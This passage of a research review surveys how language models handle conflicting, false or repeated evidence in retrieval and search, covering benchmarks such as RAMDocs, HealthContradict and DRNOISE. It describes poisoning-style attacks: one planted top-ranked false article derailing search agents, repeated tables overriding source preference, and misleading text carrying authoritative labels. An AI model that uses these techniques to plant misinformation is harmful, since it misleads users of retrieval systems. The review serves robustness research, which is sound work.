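The memorization ratio counts final answers, so it misses a passage that makes a model doubt its answer without changing it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure changes in the model's probabilities instead. The persuasion score of a text c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ P(a | c, q) · log [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ], summed over all answers a

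P(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer when the model reads c before the question, and P(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the texts that might come before the question. A score of zero means c doesn't change the probabilities. If the model on average gives "Germany" 90% and "Taiwan" 10%, and a false passage changes these to 20% and 80%, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms. A passage that raises "Germany" from 90% to 99% scores only 0.07 because it changes the probabilities much less.

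The susceptibility score describes the question instead of the text. It averages the persuasion scores of all the texts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q) = Σ P(c) · ψ(c, q), summed over all texts c

This is how much reading a text reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer, on average. Du and colleagues sampled 600 short texts for each of 122 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country. They used only the probabilities of the next token, which may not distinguish two answers that begin the same way. Half of the people, places and other subjects were real, and GPT-4 invented the rest.

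The six Pythia models tested had not been tuned to follow instructions. Texts that mentioned the question's subject were significantly more persuasive than texts that did not, for 95% to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. Negated statements were more persuasive than plain ones for some questions and less persuasive for others, with no consistent pattern.

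Models were harder to sway about familiar subjects. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

These results are evidence against any explanation based entirely on fine-tuning. Relevance already made a text persuasive in models that had not been trained to answer questions from Wikipedia or to follow prompts. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that Pythia-6.9B usually still gave the answer it had memorized, because a text can shift the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. Du and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, so their results don't show which of its training stages mattered most.

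A large shift also does not show which source is wrong. Pham Van and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model harder towards its context the more the context changes the model's probabilities. When the context was wrong, the push averaged 0.375 on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer alone and 0.367 on questions that it could not. On the questions it could answer alone, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer for 69.7% of the wrong contexts, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary reader.

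### Training on conflicting evidence

If clean training is part of the problem, training on conflicts should help. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a set of 943 examples, keeping 81 of them for validation. The models learned to judge whether each retrieved document supports an answer, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. The test used 736 new examples and three prompts, which ranged from 40 to 1,965 words.

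After training, the models were much better at refusing when the documents could not support an answer. Their F1 score for refusal was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 after it, with every prompt. They did not consistently get better at adopting the correct answer as their own conclusion. They did so more often in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce. All four models improved with the longest prompt, but three got worse with the shortest.

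The study is a weak test of resistance to falsehood, because only 20 of its 943 examples involved misinformation. Most of the others contained documents that agreed, complemented each other, expressed different opinions or were out of date. The test questions were new but involved the same types of conflict as in training. The study therefore shows that models can learn when to refuse, but not whether more examples of misinformation would teach them to pick the true document.

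Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained a separate detector on facts from Wikidata, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. Their system, TCR, gives a language model three signals: how closely the passage matches the question in meaning, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model can probably answer from memory. With Llama 3 8B, adding distracting passages at a rate of 30% lowered TCR's exact match by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 for a model that was only prompted. Without further training, TCR also did better on biomedical questions (an F1 score of 55.8, compared with 46.7) and financial questions (52.7, compared with 44.1).

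An independent retest of TCR was much less favourable. Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that gives a model the same question with right, missing, wrong or contradictory facts from Wikidata. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. With Llama 3.1 8B, TCR scored 17.0 and an ordinary reader scored 27.5. TCR was also about 14 points behind the ordinary reader on ClashEval, a benchmark of mostly altered documents. The retest used a slightly different model and came from researchers with a competing method, but it suggests that TCR's gains don't carry over to every kind of conflict.

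Their own method leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small components around it. One estimates how reliable each remembered fact is. The other, a selector, estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct. The user states what share π of contexts is likely to be right, and the selector adjusts the probability of any answer taken from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

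Here logit P is log(P / (1 − P)), and π₀ is the share of right contexts in training, 25%. An answer with a probability of 60% falls to 33% if the user expects only 10% of contexts to be right, and rises to 95% if the user expects 80%. The system gives its most probable answer if that probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise abstains. An operator who knows roughly how many documents are false can therefore adjust the trust that clean training builds into FiD.

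On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the best alternative scored 29.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. When the context was wrong, the system scored 17.9 with Qwen, while the ordinary reader scored −63.9.

The gains carried over only partly to new conflicts. On ClashEval, which Pham Van and Tran had not used in development, the system with Llama beat the ordinary reader by 11.1 points, but its score was −29.1. A method that ignored the document and often abstained did better, scoring −9.5. The selector was also badly overconfident there, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the models knew little, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, while the ordinary reader scored 11.4.

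## Newer models on benchmarks of conflicting evidence

Most tests of FiD and GPT-3.5 used conflicts that the experimenters created, but some later benchmarks use real web pages that contradict each other. Newer models have had mixed results on conflicting evidence. GPT-4o usually picked the correct one of two contradictory health pages. But when GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had to search for the evidence themselves, a single false document eliminated most of their correct answers.

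### Search results that disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often ordinary search results conflict. They searched Google for 1,510 questions that AmbigQA labels as unambiguous and collected up to ten results for each. Crowd workers noted the answer each result gave. For about 25% of the questions, the results gave at least two different answers, and for 10% they gave three or more.

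One question is when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out. In June 2024, Google's top ten results suggested 2 July 2011, 17 June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. His first studio album, *Section.80*, came out in July 2011. Two results count as conflicting if someone reading each one alone would give different answers, so a page about something slightly different can cause a conflict even if nobody planted it and everything on it is true.

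For each question in the resulting dataset, QACC, a single crowd worker chose the answer that counts as correct. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and agreed with the worker's answer on 88% of them, so perhaps one accepted answer in eight is open to dispute.

Liu and colleagues gave three models the search results and one worked example. The table gives exact match.

| Model | Results agree | Results conflict |
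|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0% | 42.5% |

The conflicts may not have caused the whole gap, because the two columns cover different questions. Nearly 40% of the questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who". If "how" questions are also harder, models would do worse on them even if the results agreed.

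The crowd workers also wrote a sentence explaining each answer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Phi-3 to give only the answer and another to write an explanation first, using the workers' sentences as examples. On questions with conflicting results, writing explanations raised exact match from 44.4% to 47.3%. Judging by the scores, the test set had 207 such questions, so the model answered six more correctly. On questions whose results agreed, exact match rose more, from 51.3% to 57.3%. The explanations therefore seem to have improved Phi-3's answers in general more than its handling of conflicts.

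A second test suggests the same. Liu and colleagues collected Google results for 3,610 Natural Questions items and swapped names in half of the results. The model trained with explanations scored about 3 points higher throughout than the model trained without them, but their losses were similar, at 4.1 and 4.6 points respectively.

Liu and colleagues also tried Hong and colleagues' instruction to find and ignore altered passages, with a worked example that used the workers' judgements to show which search results were wrong. On questions with conflicts, the instruction lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 3.4 points and Claude's by 4.4. Fine-tuning Phi-3 on such judgements lowered its score by 6.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a method designed for altered passages is poorly suited to real disagreements. That can't be the whole reason, because the instruction lowered Claude's score by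 9 points even when the search results agreed.

### Following the majority

When the search results conflicted, the crowd workers' most common reason for choosing an answer was that more results supported it. Jin and colleagues found that models also tend to follow the majority, but their evidence comes from one model, Llama 2 7B. They gave it 5, 10 or 20 passages for each Natural Questions item and varied the ratio of true passages to false ones written by ChatGPT from 2:1 to 1:2. They also tested sets that were all true or all false.

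Llama's preference for the majority answer does not show that it counts passages, because a model that took its answer from one passage at random would also give the majority answer most of the time.

In another test, Jin and colleagues gave eight models equal numbers of true and false passages, so there was no majority to follow. They measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Recall fell from 72.0% to 61.1% for ChatGPT and from 71.0% to 41.8% for FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Five of the eight models gave answers that shared more words with the false passages than with the true ones. This may be because ChatGPT wrote each false passage to support a particular answer, while a genuine Wikipedia passage may mention the correct answer only in passing.

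In QACC, at least half of the web results supported the same answer for only 29% of the questions with conflicting results. Telling the models to take a majority vote raised Phi-3's score on these questions by 2.4 points and Claude's by 1.9, but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 1.9. Each change amounts to four or five questions.

### Several correct answers and a false one

A majority vote also fails when a question has more than one correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* tests this with RAMDocs, a dataset that combines ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents.

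One question asks what year Michael Jordan was born. The first document is about the basketball player and gives 1963. The second is about a computer scientist of the same name and gives 1956. The third wrongly gives the basketball player's birth year as 1998, and the fourth describes his college career without giving a birth year. A correct response must include both 1963 and 1956 and leave out 1998, so a response that gives only 1963 scores zero.

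RAMDocs has 500 questions, each with one to three correct answers. The researchers found the true documents with a web search, cut them into pieces of up to 100 words and kept the pieces that contained a correct answer. They made each false document by replacing the answer in another retrieved document with a wrong one. On average, a question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 are true, 0.6 false and 1.1 irrelevant. At least 39% of the questions therefore have no false document, so RAMDocs tests whether a model finds every correct answer at least as much as whether it avoids false ones.

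The researchers also propose a debate method, MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the same model argues for each document:

1. Each copy reads the question and one document, and gives an answer with an explanation.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all these responses and writes a combined answer with its reasons.
3. Each of the other copies reads the aggregator's text alongside its own document, and keeps or changes its answer.
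4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no copy changes its answer. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

The method is meant to keep several documents about the basketball player from outweighing a single document about the scientist. The table compares it with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval is an older dataset in which the documents contradict each other but each question has only one correct answer.

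| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

On FaithEval, debate raised scores by 16 to 19 points. GPT-4o mini scored lower there with a single prompt than with no documents (31.0%), and debate raised it above that level. On RAMDocs, debate added only 1.8 to 5.8 points, and Llama's 1.8-point gain equals nine questions out of 500. GPT-4o mini must have answered fewer than 500 questions, because its 2.5% score without documents would otherwise mean 12.5 correct answers.

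Much of the benefit seems to come from reading the documents separately, not from the debate. For Llama on FaithEval, the second and third rounds contributed 5.3 of the 15.8 points gained. The rest came from the first round, in which each copy of the model answers alone and the aggregator combines the answers. This resembles the voting that Pan and colleagues used with GPT-3.5, except that the aggregator weighs explanations and can accept more than one answer. With an average of 5.5 documents and three rounds, debate takes about 20 calls to the model instead of one.

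Reading the documents separately doesn't alone show which one is false. The prompts include the Michael Jordan question as a worked example, and its explanation rejects 1998 as his birth year because it differs from the "correct information" in the first document. This assumes that the first document is correct, which the model is supposed to work out. The explanation also dismisses the fourth document as useless, although that document describes Jordan winning a college championship in 1982, sixteen years before the false birth date. A model could have used this to reject 1998 without knowing anything about basketball.

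The researchers then tested Llama on two sets of 200 questions with two correct answers each. In the first set, one document supported each correct answer, and they added between one and three documents supporting the same false answer. Exact match with a single prompt fell by 46%. Debate also lost accuracy but remained the best method at every level. The second set had no false documents. One correct answer had a single supporting document, and the other had between one and three. As this imbalance grew, exact match with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because Llama more often left out the answer with less support. The imbalance affected debate much less.

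### Health pages with opposite answers

In QACC, a crowd worker decided which answer was correct. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) instead uses answers that experts based on scientific evidence. Its questions come from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a series of research competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC assessors had judged whether each web page answered a question with yes or no. *HealthContradict* contains 920 pairs of pages with opposite answers, covering 81 questions. The pages average 2,347 words, far longer than the passages FiD read.

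One question is "Can coffee help you lose weight?" The page labelled correct recommends green coffee for weight loss, while the page labelled incorrect denies that coffee can "magically" make people lose weight. The supporting evidence, an analysis of several studies, concludes that caffeine might reduce weight and body fat. A careful reader could accept both that analysis and the page labelled incorrect. The labels record only whether a page gives the accepted answer, not how well it argues.

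Zhang and colleagues tested six open models with one to eight billion parameters and two commercial models. Each had to answer yes or no. The table gives accuracy for five of the eight.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct page, then incorrect | Incorrect page, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
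| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The accepted answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would score 73.5%. Llama and Qwen scored lower than that when they read both pages.

GPT-4o, by contrast, did better with two contradictory pages than with none, in either order. This result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' own statement that every model did worse with both pages than with none, as do their results for a small biomedical model and for GPT-4.1 mini when the correct page came first. GPT-4o therefore often recognised the correct page, or at least drew useful information from the pair. Swapping the pages still changed its accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, so at least 123 of its 920 answers changed. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu likewise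 found higher accuracy with the correct page first.

The results with only an incorrect page are harder to interpret, because the prompt included an instruction to answer from the page. A model that always followed that instruction would have been wrong every time, so GPT-4.1 mini's 42.3% partly reflects how closely it followed the instruction.

Meditron3-8B is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on medical text. It scored 20 to 25 points higher than Llama with both pages present, but only 4.5 points higher with no page. Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps a model use correct pages and resist incorrect ones. With no page, both models gave the accepted answer, "no", to the question "Can cell phones cause cancer?" With an incorrect page, Llama switched to "yes" with a probability of 87%, while Meditron3 kept "no" with a probability of 59%.

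Even a correct page lowered Llama's accuracy, from 77.9% to 70.0%, so false information can't explain all of its trouble. Both models did best with the shortest inputs, but Meditron3 handled long ones better than Llama. Meditron3's advantage may therefore come partly from reading long medical pages more reliably, whether or not they are true. The second biomedical model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, used correct pages better than its base model but was misled more often by incorrect ones.

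The 920 pairs also cover only 81 questions, about eleven pairs per question, so they are not independent tests. A model that happens to know the answer to a frequently repeated question gets credit for it many times.

### Edited and naturally occurring conflicts

Experimenters who edit passages can ask a model the same question with and without the edit and measure the edit's effect by the difference in score. They also know the false answer, so they can count how often the model repeats it. But editing may leave traces, as Hong and colleagues feared when they made MacNoise, and the experimenters choose how many passages are false. A score on edited passages therefore doesn't show how often a system would be wrong in ordinary use.

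Naturally occurring conflicts show what disagreement on the web looks like. Only a study of real search results could have found that a quarter of clear factual questions bring up different answers. But real results have no unaltered version for comparison, and someone has to decide which answer is correct. A model that does badly may have relied on a false page, misinterpreted a difficult question, or given a defensible answer that the annotator rejected.

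HealthContradict has some of the advantages of both. Its web pages existed before the study, so they contain no traces of the experimenters' editing. Zhang and colleagues tested each question with the correct page alone, the incorrect page alone, and both together, so they could also measure the effect of adding a contradiction. But they never supplied more than one page for each side. A real search might return nine pages supporting one answer and one supporting the other, and the model could then also use the number of pages to choose between them.

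RAMDocs combines real ambiguity with artificial falsehoods. One example uses human-written documents about two real men named Michael Jordan, one of whom is a computer scientist, but the researchers inserted a false date, 1998. The benchmark's overall score does not distinguish a model that repeats the false date from one that leaves out the computer scientist.

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. GPT-4o mini's scores of 42.5% on QACC's questions with conflicts and 25.0% on RAMDocs don't show that it resists natural conflicts better than edited ones, because QACC asks for one short answer, while RAMDocs requires every correct answer and no false one. Always answering "no" scores 73.5% on HealthContradict, but giving the same answer to every question would score close to zero on QACC or RAMDocs.

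Even within one study, the choice of questions can affect a model's score more than the conflicts do. With the same kind of prompt, Phi-3 scored 49.6% on all of QACC and 30.3% on Natural Questions with unaltered Google results. Liu and colleagues had excluded ambiguous questions from QACC from the start, and later removed those for which the workers found no correct answer in the results. The resulting 19-point difference is more than four times the drop in Phi-3's score when they swapped names in half of the Natural Questions results.

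### Models that search for themselves

In all these tests, the model had to answer from the documents it was given. Many newer systems can search several times, open pages and reason at length before answering, so they could look for confirmation when they find a suspicious claim. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, had GPT-5 generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote questions about these worlds and discarded any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587. The tested models could take up to 100 steps to search and read articles. In the altered condition, the first search returned one false article as its top result, written to contradict the correct answer with invented figures, studies or quotations. The true articles remained available.

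GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Shah and Ozgur report similar drops for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, so the ability to reason at length did not prevent the drops. The models rarely searched further when sources disagreed and remained highly confident in their wrong answers. The correct claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false ones usually appeared in only one, so a model that searched more could have found the disagreement. However, no single true article contained the complete answer, which made the false article easier to use.

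*DRNOISE* (2026) tests newer models and makes this contrast explicit. Each of its 100 tasks requires the model to work out an answer from business records. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The model has to combine lists of suppliers, certificate dates and arrival times. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components, but no document states that answer. In the altered condition, the researchers add one short trade article that names Orison Fabrication instead.

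Each model could search up to 100 times and received five results per search. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted answer on tasks it had solved without the false document.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
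| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen could solve few of the tasks to begin with, so its small loss doesn't show resistance. One document among many eliminated most of the other four models' success. The result also held with MiroFlow, a different system for running research agents, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

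Further tests suggest that GPT-5.4 went wrong mostly while gathering evidence. With the false document present, it found at least one true record on every task, but it searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. It seems to have stopped looking once it had a plausible answer.

In a further test, the prompt contained all the records for each task, about 16 on average, so the model did not have to search for them. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. Unlike FiD and GPT-3.5, it nearly always rejected a direct false statement when it had the evidence to refute it. It could not have succeeded by copying, because the tasks required it to work out the correct answer.

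Searching too little does not explain every failure. The researchers describe two tasks in which GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer even though its searches had already returned records that contradicted it. They do not estimate how common such cases are.

Other changes recovered part of the loss. In the single run used for these comparisons, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks with the false document present:

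| Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Two instructions to check summaries against records | 67 and 64 |
| One set of records replaced by a report stating the correct answer | 63 |

The specific instructions describe the kind of deception used in the test, so they show that GPT-5.4 can check such claims, but not that an operator could protect it against an unknown kind. The last change, adding a true report that stated the correct answer, shows how much the test's design contributes to the result. In the standard test, only the false document states an answer. With the true report added, GPT-5.4 solved five times as many tasks, but it still adopted the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document.

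Real searches often return a page that states the correct answer directly, so *DRNOISE* probably overstates how often these models would be misled on ordinary factual questions. The benchmark more closely resembles tasks such as checking a company's accounts, where someone has to assemble the answer from records. Both studies used invented facts, so the models could not check a claim against what they had learned in training, as they might with a famous basketball player's birth year. Neither study tested how models handle conflicting pages from real web searches.

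A brief search in October 2026 found no comparable test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which are newer than the models in these two studies.

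## Whether models take account of the source

In most of the early tests, the model could not identify who had written a passage. The only source information FiD received was little more than the title of a Wikipedia article, and GPT-3.5 read passages from the same collection. A model with no information about a subject could still prefer a public registry to an anonymous post if it were told the source of each. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave source information to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models gave more weight to official sources, but showing them a social media user's claim twice reversed this preference.

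### Equally plausible claims from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of a claim's source, using claims that a model could not check from memory. They took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 contradictory pairs. They presented the claims in tables instead of prose, which rules out differences in writing style. In one pair, a small business owner called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 according to one table and 14 August 1987 according to the other. When neither table had a source, the models chose the altered version 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so they had no strong preference for either version.

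The researchers invented the sources too. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspaper names combined common American titles with invented places. Individuals were either people with ordinary names or social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Each prompt contained two tables, A and B, and asked for the disputed detail. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, rescaled so that the two added up to one, and calculated

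preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% without sources, because it tends to choose whichever table comes first. If this rises to 75% when the prompt attributes A to the registry and B to a social media user, the source preference is 20 percentage points towards the registry. If it stays at 55%, the source preference is zero, even though the model still favours A. The researchers tested every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Models that chose more by position tended to show weaker source preferences, so the averages may understate the effect of the source.

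### The ranking of sources

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was an unknown social media user. Among named sources, government ranked first and newspapers second in the combined ranking, with people and social media users below them. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both people and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels, reworded the instruction or removed the mention of sources from it.

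Models also favoured newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000, and users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. When the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article's ID number, the preference disappeared, so the large number alone did not explain it. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. Across 15 comparisons and 13 models, the stated preference matched the actual one in direction but was stronger in 139 of 195 cases. In 38 cases, the two preferences went in opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to tables from younger people but named older people as more credible. Asking a model which sources it trusts may therefore give an operator a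 poor description of how it uses them.

In another test, the models could answer "Can't be answered". With no sources, that was the only justified response, since the tables were equally plausible. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59.4%). Adding sources made little difference to most models. It lowered the figure for Qwen2.5-32B to 45.8%, which is reasonable if a source helps to settle the question. The increase for Qwen2.5-14B, from 46.2% to 55.9%, is harder to explain.

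### Repetition and majority

Models tend to follow the majority of passages, but the majority's answer usually also appears more often in the prompt. To separate these two effects, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a claim from social media in three arrangements. The last column gives the average change in preference compared with one table from each side.

| Support for the social media claim | Times its table appears | Change in preference |
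|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table repeated | 2 | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they kept to the government's claim when two users shared a single table.

A simple calculation shows how far this is from weighing evidence. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time and a user 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start. With one user against it, the agency's answer is correct with probability

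(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 86%

A second independent user lowers this to 80%. A repetition by the same user should leave it at 86%, because it adds no evidence. The models reacted almost as strongly to the repetition as to a second user, and hardly reacted to a second user whose name appeared without another copy of the table. They mostly responded to how often the text appeared. This may be one reason the restated answers written by GPT-3.5 did so much damage. A system that measures confidence by counting matching passages has a similar weakness.

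Repetition was also effective when the repeated table had no source. An instruction to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect in the Qwen models, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, read each pair of tables once. A trainable copy, the student, read the same pair both with and without a repeated table, and training pushed its probabilities towards the teacher's:

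L = 0.2 · D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher's probabilities always come from the prompt without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the original ones, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears again. The training examples used 12 entities, with newspapers and people as sources, while the test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources.

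In the comparison between government and unattributed tables, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for government without repetition fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept about 72.5% of it. In the comparison between government and social media users, training reduced the effect of repetition by 78.3% and raised the preference for government from 3.4 points to 9.1. Schuster and colleagues call this a slight increase, but the new preference is nearly three times the original.

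These results also include a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility, so they do not show the effect of the training alone. The student learned to copy the teacher's preferences, sensible or not. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their test. On the web, however, copies are often reworded, and some repeated claims come from independent witnesses, so deleting those claims would remove useful evidence.

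### Rating websites

A deployed system usually has the address of each page, and a model may already know something about the site. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to rate 10,000 web domains. They compared the ratings with PageRank, a Google score that is higher for sites linked from other important sites. Qwen3-32B reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when it judged two domains at a time by name alone, where 1 is a perfect match.

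Showing the models text from the sites often made their ratings worse. When Llama 3 8B scored ten domains together, the text lowered its correlation from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is different from fluent writing. But text helped with pairs of domains that had similar PageRank, and it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 36% to 75% when the model gave each domain a score. The paper's summary leaves this out and describes the harm from text as consistent.

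They also tested whether such ratings improve answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as whether drinking water with meals impairs digestion, and collected ten web pages for each from both high-ranking and low-ranking sites. The model scored the pages and kept the best few before answering. The authority filter scored a page by its address alone, the relevance filter by how well it matched the question, and the usefulness filter by how much it would help answer the question. The table shows accuracy when the model kept three pages.

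| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points. Filtering by relevance lowered it for four of the five models, perhaps because the misleading pages were closely on topic. The gain from authority probably depends on the questions, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites often publish plausible errors. PageRank can be a poor guide on other subjects. Yao and colleagues point out that a respected specialist blog may rank below a general news aggregator, and that some official sites rank low because few other sites link to them.

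When models rate the credibility of news sites, they agree with each other more than with experts. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, cite a 2025 audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated news sites by name. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with expert ratings. If the models share mistakes, consulting several would do little to correct the ratings. The larger models also tended to decline to rate little-known sites.

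Eldifrawi and colleagues took the opposite approach and hid the name. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had Llama 3.3 70B check each article's claims against Google results and look for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A decision tree then combined the results, giving newer articles more weight. An article published two years before the site's latest one counted a third as much. The method predicted how Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had graded each site's factual reporting with 90% accuracy without the extra weight and 95% with it. An earlier method that relied on information a model already had about the sites reached 84.9%, and most of its errors were on 30 new sites.

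Text helped here but often hurt in *AuthorityBench*, probably because the two studies test predictions of different things. *AuthorityBench* uses links, which measure a site's prominence, and a snippet of text reveals little about that. This study uses checks of many individual articles, which give some evidence of a site's accuracy. But the checks depend on Google's results, so a false claim that dominates those results could pass as true.

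### False claims with authoritative labels

Schuster and colleagues supplied the sources in their prompts, but an attacker can write a source into the false text. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about 30 billion parameters on facts they had answered correctly almost every time in 30 attempts. The researchers then put a misleading text before the question and attributed it to a source of low, medium or high credibility, ranging from friends to blogs to academic papers and well-known news outlets.

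Some of the texts were true statements about the correct answer, with its name replaced by a wrong one. Others contained only true statements, but about the wrong person or thing. In one example from the study, the question is who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The correct answer is Marcelo Viana, and the misleading one is another mathematician, Jacob Palis.

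Xu and colleagues also measured how consistently each model answered related questions, such as those about other facts of Viana's career. After the models read one misleading text with a source, accuracy fell by 19% to 24% on the third of facts with the weakest related knowledge and by 12% to 15% on the third with the strongest. Qwen3's accuracy fell more with a label of medium or high authority than with one of low authority, especially where its related knowledge was weak. Most of the overall drop cannot be attributed to the label, however, because a misleading text can reduce accuracy without one.

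Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped. For Qwen3, it reduced the drop on the weakly supported facts from 24.3% to 15.4%. Asking Qwen3 to reason step by step before answering increased the drop to 40.4%. The reasoning may have given the misleading text more influence, though Xu and colleagues do not establish why the two methods differed.

### When reputation is a reasonable guide

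A model can prefer a reputable source without judging whether its claim is true. Sarah Kim has no real date of birth, so a model that chooses the registry's date cannot be recognising a fact. If the experimenters swap the two sources, it will tend to choose the other date. A source's reputation reflects how reliable it usually is, so it supports the source's rare mistakes as much as its accurate statements.

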